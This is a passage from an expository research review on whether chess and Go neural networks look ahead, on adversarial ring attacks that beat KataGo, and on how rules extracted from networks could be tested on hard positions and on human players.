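*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, extends the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. According to the abstract, the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, is weak. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, though it varies greatly between types of puzzle.

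Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 matters most when the second move captures on the first move's square and the third lands elsewhere. If all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Head 12 is also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer responds more to lines that don't. A rule extracted from one kind of puzzle could therefore fail in another, even if the future moves look equally simple to a person.

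Some of the mechanism seems to be general. Head 12 responds to a similar pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. When the pattern occurs in moves three to five, the head can carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square.

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible first moves, each followed by a predictable reply and third move. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares the two. But the effects were small and differed between groups of puzzles, the largest of which had 111.

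### Tracing a move through the whole network

These experiments test squares and heads that researchers had reason to think mattered. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks down the activity of a newer Leela Chess Zero network, BT4, into features. In each layer, a transcoder replaces the calculation done separately at every square, and a second sparse model replaces the attention heads. Each of these two models has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active at a square. Researchers can also see which squares a feature in the attention model got its information from.

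To build a pathway for a move, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and recorded how much the move's probability changed. For their main example, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects. They connected an earlier feature to a later one if removing the earlier one changed the later one's activation by more than 10%.

They applied this method to the position with the knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway contains features for the pawn that defends g6 and a cluster of features for a rook attack on h4. Other features carry the information about h4 back to g6. This agrees with the earlier patching results, and the features also indicate what kind of information moves between the squares.

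The most detailed checks use a different position, where White can mate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen and a black knight blocks the rook that would otherwise defend h7.

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three bishop features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
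| Subtract twice the contribution of each bishop feature | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the black rook's defence onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

The last two rows are the most convincing, because removing the feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn it appears to represent. The 0.7% is weaker evidence, because it comes from subtracting the feature's contribution twice, which reverses the feature rather than removing it and may create activations that never occur in play. The position is also unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, and a mate in one doesn't require a third move.

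Some of the features have readable conditions about future moves. One marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. This description fits 98.3% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 39.5% of the squares that fit. The rule "If a rook could give check here within two moves, the feature is active" would therefore be wrong more often than right. A usable rule would need further conditions that nobody has identified.

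The replacement models also leave out part of the calculation. They explain over 60% of the variation in every layer's output, but the attention models do less well in the middle layers, where the third move's square mattered most in the patching experiments. Lin and colleagues report that the pathways for a position's top two moves share only about 7% of their main features, and take this as evidence of parallel reasoning about different moves. However, the policy head reads each move from its own two squares, so even a network that didn't look ahead would probably show little overlap.

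### Look-ahead or learned association

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still doubt that the network looks ahead. It may have learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the black king is on h8, the queen controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would also learn exceptions, such as positions where a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. This pattern would depend on information from h4, so patching h4 would lower the knight move's probability. But the network would be matching a pattern several moves deep without working out what happens after the sacrifice.

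The interventions show that the network doesn't choose the knight move from the pieces around g6 alone, and that it uses information about h4. They can't show how the network arrived at that information. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

The difference is probably one of degree. The least general network would recognise the mate only with these pieces on these squares. A more general one would recognise any rook mate on the h-file, and a still more general one would handle any forced sequence short enough for its layers. The piece-specific heads, and a head that works at different stages of a line, suggest that the network does more than memorise positions, but its separate treatment of checkmates and sacrifices suggests that its method is less general than a search procedure.

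Unfamiliar positions would be a better test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different chess network on data that excluded certain kinds of position, such as those with three white queens or two bishops of one colour on same-coloured squares. On puzzles with these features, the network found the whole solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose a strong engine's top move only 2% of the time. The puzzle result is evidence against simple memorisation of positions. But the puzzles may contain familiar tactics with unfamiliar pieces elsewhere on the board, and the study tested only the network's moves, not the activations behind them.

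One commenter on the look-ahead research proposed removing a tactical pattern from the data used to train checkmate prediction, but keeping it in the data used to train move choice. A network that follows its own predicted moves and evaluates the final position should still recognise the mate. If both predictions used the same layers, though, success would be ambiguous, because those layers could learn the pattern from the move data.

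The sort of rule one could extract depends on whether the network has learned associations or a general procedure. Each association might have a condition that a player can check, but there could be thousands of associations. A general procedure might reduce to "play the sacrifice if the continuation works", which is short and true, but the player would still have to read out the continuation.

### What carries over to Go

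The chess experiments use a transformer that treats each square as a token, which lets a researcher replace all the activations for h4 in one layer. A convolutional network such as Leela Zero allows nearly the same intervention, because a researcher can replace all the channel values at one point. But it has no attention weights, and its convolutions mix information from different points as they pass it on, so a researcher can't cut a single connection between two points.

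In chess, the effects were strongest when the reply landed on the square of the first move. This can't normally happen in Go, because a stone stays on its point until the opponent captures it by playing somewhere else. Go sequences are most like chess lines whose moves all land on different squares, and the effects were weaker in those lines. Researchers studying Go should therefore expect smaller effects or look for different ones.

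A second difference is that in Go, the point of the third move is often a reasonable place to play now, which makes the results harder to interpret. If patching that point changes the first move's score, the network may have been comparing two candidates for the current turn rather than looking ahead. The clearest test cases would be positions where the third move is illegal at first, for example because an opponent's stone occupies that point until the first move captures it.

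### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on a Go network with transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues' ResTNet would be manageable to study because it has only three such blocks. KataGo's new transformers are much stronger, but the researcher would have to exclude ladders because KataGo takes ladder information as input.

The researcher would collect positions in which a deep search finds one good first move, a forced reply and one good third move. As in chess, a weak network should miss the player's moves and the strong one should find them. A program would then add, remove or shift one stone, and keep changes that make the first move bad according to the strong network but barely affect the weak network's output. It must reject boards where a group has no liberties. If the network receives earlier positions as input, the researcher would also need to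 retrain it to play equally well without them.

The next step is to patch the activations at the third move's point after each block. Because tactical moves in Go tend to be close together, the researcher could compare the effect with that of patching other points at the same distance from the first move. If patching the third move's point has a larger effect, she could zero the attention weights that carry information from it to the first move's point, then do the same for the matched points and compare the results.

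A probe for the third move would need the usual controls, an untrained network and the raw board. To distinguish a general procedure from association, a researcher could train the probe on one family of tactics, such as captures, and test it on another, such as moves that destroy an eye. If the probe worked only on captures, that would suggest the network had learned separate patterns, although it might instead store the two kinds of move differently.

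Suppose the tests show that the network's score for a sacrifice at P depends on a later cut at R. The candidate rule would be:

If the opponent has to capture the stone at P, and the player can then cut at R, the logit of P is higher than it would be without the cut.

The researcher could measure the effect by comparing four versions of the position, with the capture forced or not and the cut available or not. The cut should raise the logit of P much more when the capture is forced. If it raises the logit equally in both cases, the network is probably responding to a weakness at R, and the rule shouldn't mention a future move.

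## Testing the rules on hard positions and on human players

Two rules can agree in nearly every position that players reach, so researchers need rare, hard positions to tell which one describes the network. They also need experiments on people to learn whether either rule helps anyone play better.

### Capturing a ring

The most revealing hard positions come from a program that learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained this adversary on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but its search ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

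The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

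| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits (search steps), KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Scientific American quotes Wu calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

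Leela Zero has the weakness too. The adversary beat it in 6.1% of games. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, also beat it himself when it was using 100,000 visits per move. The adversary's low win rate probably reflects its lack of training against Leela Zero, since Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program all badly misjudge test positions with rings.

### Defences that stop one attack

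From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced the convolutions with a transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

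| Defended program | Defender's visits per move | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences do make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defender could also beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds, but it had not learned to deal with rings in general. The attacks differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and people find all of them about equally easy to handle.

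A rule extracted from a defended network could therefore have a condition that fits only the rings in that network's training data. Another attacker exploited a blind spot that doesn't involve rings. It won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the ban on repeating the board stopped it from recapturing.

Ju and colleagues report better results for ResTNet, their network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. They took 24 openings that already contained a ring and played each one 30 times against Wang and colleagues' adversary. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against their convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. But nobody trained a new attacker against ResTNet, and Tseng and colleagues' defenders also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

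Ju and colleagues also gave both networks an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error on the ring positions was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Since the right answer is always 1 or −1, a network that output 0 everywhere would have an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore tended to predict the wrong owner with high confidence. ResTNet did no better on average than a network that always output 0, though it may have predicted some rings correctly and others very badly.

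### Counting one eye twice

Wu has proposed that the mistake comes from how the network counts the liberties or eyes of a large group. A convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network has to add them up by passing partial counts from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends or branches, but in a ring the counts can return to stones that have already included them.

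A simplified version with eyes shows the problem. Suppose each stone passes on the count it received from one side, plus any eye of its own, to the neighbour on the other side. In a row of 24 stones with one eye at the end, the count takes 23 steps to reach the far end, and every stone arrives at the correct total of one. Now join the ends of the row to make a ring around a 5 by 5 area. After the same 23 steps, the eye has reached each of the other 23 stones twice, once from each direction, and their total is two. More generally, after t steps in a ring of n stones with E eyes, the average total is

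E(2t + 1) / n

which keeps growing as long as the network passes the counts on. A network that handles long rows correctly would therefore overcount in a ring of the same length unless it also kept track of which stones it had already counted. Programmers make a similar mistake when their code follows links between items without recording which ones it has visited.

Training does little to correct the error because large, weak rings are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

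Wu's original example used liberties, but he expects the same error with eyes and thinks eyes would be easier to study. A second eye makes a group safe whatever surrounds it, whereas the value of an extra liberty depends on the fight. KataGo also receives literal liberty counts as input, so any miscount in KataGo would have to involve something else, such as eyes.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Its predictions also changed greatly within two months of the new training games. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, but he had no direct confirmation.

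Tseng and colleagues' transformer is evidence against the part of the explanation that involves convolutions. Its attention isn't limited to neighbouring points, yet it still lost to ring attacks. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that evaluate positions as it does. The rarity of rings could still explain why both designs learn only an approximation, though the nine-round defender trained on many rings and remained vulnerable. Double counting plausibly explains Leela Zero's mistake, but the transformer may be making a different one.

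Wu also doubts that Leela Zero has a single correct procedure for counting liberties. Users have found positions in which it fails to detect that a large group is in atari, and he takes this as a sign that it learned heuristics built on other heuristics, which nearly always work.

### A rule that predicts its own failures

"If a group has two eyes, the network judges it alive" would fit almost every ordinary game. So would "If the eye counts reaching a group's stones add up to two, the network judges it alive." If Wu's estimate is right, a sample of 1,000 games would contain less than one large, weak ring on average, so fidelity in ordinary games can't show which rule describes the network. The rules disagree about a ring with one eye:

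| Group | Actual status | Prediction from counting eyes correctly | Prediction from double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row with one eye | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Row with two eyes | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Ring with one eye | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Ring with two eyes | Alive | Alive | Alive |

A researcher could build these four boards for Leela Zero. Each ring would need a living enemy group inside it and strong enemy stones outside, so that it could live only by making a second eye. To turn the ring into a row, she would change one of its stones to the other colour without letting the group inside escape. Leela Zero does not predict who owns each point, so the group should be large enough to decide the game. She would compare the value before the tanh, averaged over the eight rotations and reflections.

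If double counting explains the mistake, adding a second eye should raise the value a lot for the row but hardly at all for the ring. If the network also rated the row with one eye as alive, the mistake would have some other cause, such as a general tendency to overrate large groups.

The mechanism also predicts where in the network the error should appear. In a ring of 24 stones, the two copies of the count first meet on the side opposite the eye, after about 12 steps. At two steps per block, this takes at least about six blocks, and a ring of 40 stones should need about ten. The researcher could train a probe on rows to read the number of eyes at each stone, then apply it to rings of different sizes. The total should first become wrong at a later block in larger rings, which a rule about two eyes gives no reason to expect.

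She could then use activation patching to test whether the count affects the judgement. At one stone of the ring, she would replace the activations of only the channels that carry the count with those from the board where the ring is broken. If the count travels along the stones, this should interrupt it and lower the value almost as much as breaking the ring does. Replacing the same number of unrelated channels should have little effect.

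Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring position with those on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results give this test a starting point, but also some reason to doubt that the counts go wrong within the first dozen blocks. An error there might produce an earlier difference, although it could be spread over many channels. Layer 26 may be where KataGo turns the counts into an estimate of whether the group lives.

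Even if the double-counting rule passed every test, it would be a bad rule for playing Go, because a ring with one eye still dies. Players could instead use it to recognize when to distrust the network's evaluation. The usual human rule for false eyes makes the opposite error on rings, since two eyes that look false can keep a ring alive. Players learn this as an exception, but the network would need to count eyes differently.

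### Comparing the rule, the network and a solver

With rings, a person can see that the network is wrong. In most positions nobody can be sure, so the exact solver that Husna and Müller used is valuable. It finds the stones and territory that are already safe, divides the rest of the board into separate local fights, and calculates the value of each. It can then choose a best move with certainty, but only in endgames that divide this way.

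With a solver, a researcher can compare three moves in each position: the rule's, the network's and the best one. Suppose she tests a rule on 400 endgames that each have a single best move. (The numbers are invented, but the network's success rate is close to the 73% that Husna and Müller measured for finding the most valuable move in their easier set.)

| Network's move | Rule gives the same move | Rule gives the best move instead | Rule gives another wrong move | Total |
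|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 270 | – | 20 | 290 |
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 10 | 110 |

The rule agrees with the network in 340 positions, a fidelity of 85%. It finds the best move in 300 positions, or 75%, which makes it slightly better advice than the network's own choices.

The 70 shared mistakes are the strongest evidence that the rule describes this network in particular. Any good endgame rule would match a strong network's moves when both are right. A rule that predicts 64% of the network's mistakes, including the wrong move played, must reflect something specific to that network. "Prefer a simple capture" might do well on this measure, given the tendency that Husna and Müller noticed in KataGo.

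For middle-game rules, such as those about shape, a deep search usually replaces a solver, but it is unreliable. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, the only winning move was K1, but after 25,600 visits nearly all of the search was going into F11, which loses. In another, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one with a larger search.

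Errors also persisted in actual play. In one set of games against the solver, KataGo started from won positions and, with 500 visits, kept the win in 90.8% of games. A deep search can make the same mistakes as the network, as it did in the games against the ring adversary, so shape rules should be checked by programs with different designs and with some human review.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

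The professionals who reviewed the shapes extracted from KataGo judged roughly whether they made sense, which isn't enough to show that a rule is useful. The most ambitious attempt to teach people what a game-playing network has learned was in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players might not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

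They started from AlphaZero's search rather than from human labels. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of moves and some inferior ones. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred and inferior lines, the method looks for a list of weights v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

A concept here is something the better line has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with alternatives that branch off later, which adds inequalities and makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

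The two layers the researchers focused on each contain 16,384 numbers, so a vector could easily satisfy the inequalities from one position without meaning anything elsewhere. This makes the later filtering essential. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version was trained to match the final version's policy on some of these positions and tested on the rest.

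For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less on the concept's test positions, so the gains didn't come only from extra training. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To filter for novelty, the researchers next recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those in human games did. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter measures what is unusual in human games, so a concept that passes may still be one that grandmasters understand well but seldom have the chance to use.

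The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions illustrating the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried further positions. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind AlphaZero's moves. In one example, Schut and colleagues expect most players to capture on h5 with a rook to continue a kingside attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

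This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from positions chosen by looking inside a network. But the reported improvement is relative to the same four grandmasters' earlier results, so it could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or the type of puzzle rather than from learning a concept. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so it doesn't show that the grandmasters would win more games.

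The larger gap for rule extraction is that nobody wrote the concepts down as conditions. Schut and colleagues deliberately relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. A weaker player given the same positions might notice only that AlphaZero often plays surprising queen moves.

### Improvement without extracted rules

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare each move's estimated chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. The quality of the players' moves rose significantly after superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and the new moves became better.

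The program that scores the moves is from the same family as the programs players learn from, so copying the moves it rates highest would raise a player's score even where the program is wrong. Most of the improvement is probably still real, but it doesn't show that anyone extracted rules from a network, because players can learn a great deal from the moves and win rates alone. If a program's estimated win rate drops by ten percentage points after a familiar move, a player can look for an alternative that avoids the drop and remember it. Any general principle the player draws from this is their own, and may have little to do with how the network calculates.

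Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's game records, and he used it without help from a program during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other players have since used ring attacks against several programs. The strategy also works on networks the adversary never played, though years later no one has confirmed what those networks compute.

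### A controlled trial for a Go rule

A trial must therefore compare learning from an extracted rule with learning from examples. Suppose the analysis of Leela Zero produced this exception to the usual advice about shape: make the empty triangle if the extra liberty lets your group win a race to capture an enemy group. A researcher could randomly assign amateurs of similar rank to three study groups. All three would study the same 20 positions for the same length of time, with the network's move and win rates shown.

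| Group | What it receives besides the positions |
|---|---|
| Extracted rule | The rule and its exception |
| Standard advice | "Avoid the empty triangle" |
| Examples only | Nothing |

Everyone would take a test before and after studying, and again a month later. The test should include races where making the triangle wins, similar races where it loses or isn't needed, and positions that have nothing to do with triangles. The similar races matter because people who have just learned an exception may start using it everywhere. If the first group makes more triangles in both kinds of race, it has learned only that triangles are sometimes fine.

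The main score should be the quality of the players' moves. An exact solver can sometimes judge this in simple races. In other positions, several programs and a strong player who doesn't know which group chose each move could judge it. As a separate task, the players could predict Leela Zero's moves. The test should include some positions where the network is known to be wrong, so that copying it and playing well lead to different answers.

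Four players would be far too few unless the effect was very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 16/d² people per group, or 64 for a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. If the study uses the first test to adjust for skill, and scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.7, about 33 people per group are enough.

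If the group with the extracted rule plays better than the other two, the rule adds something that neither the examples nor the old advice supplied. If that group only gets better at predicting Leela Zero's moves, the rule may be faithful to the network but doesn't help players. If all three groups improve equally, players could have learned as much by studying the network's moves, without extracting a rule from its layers.
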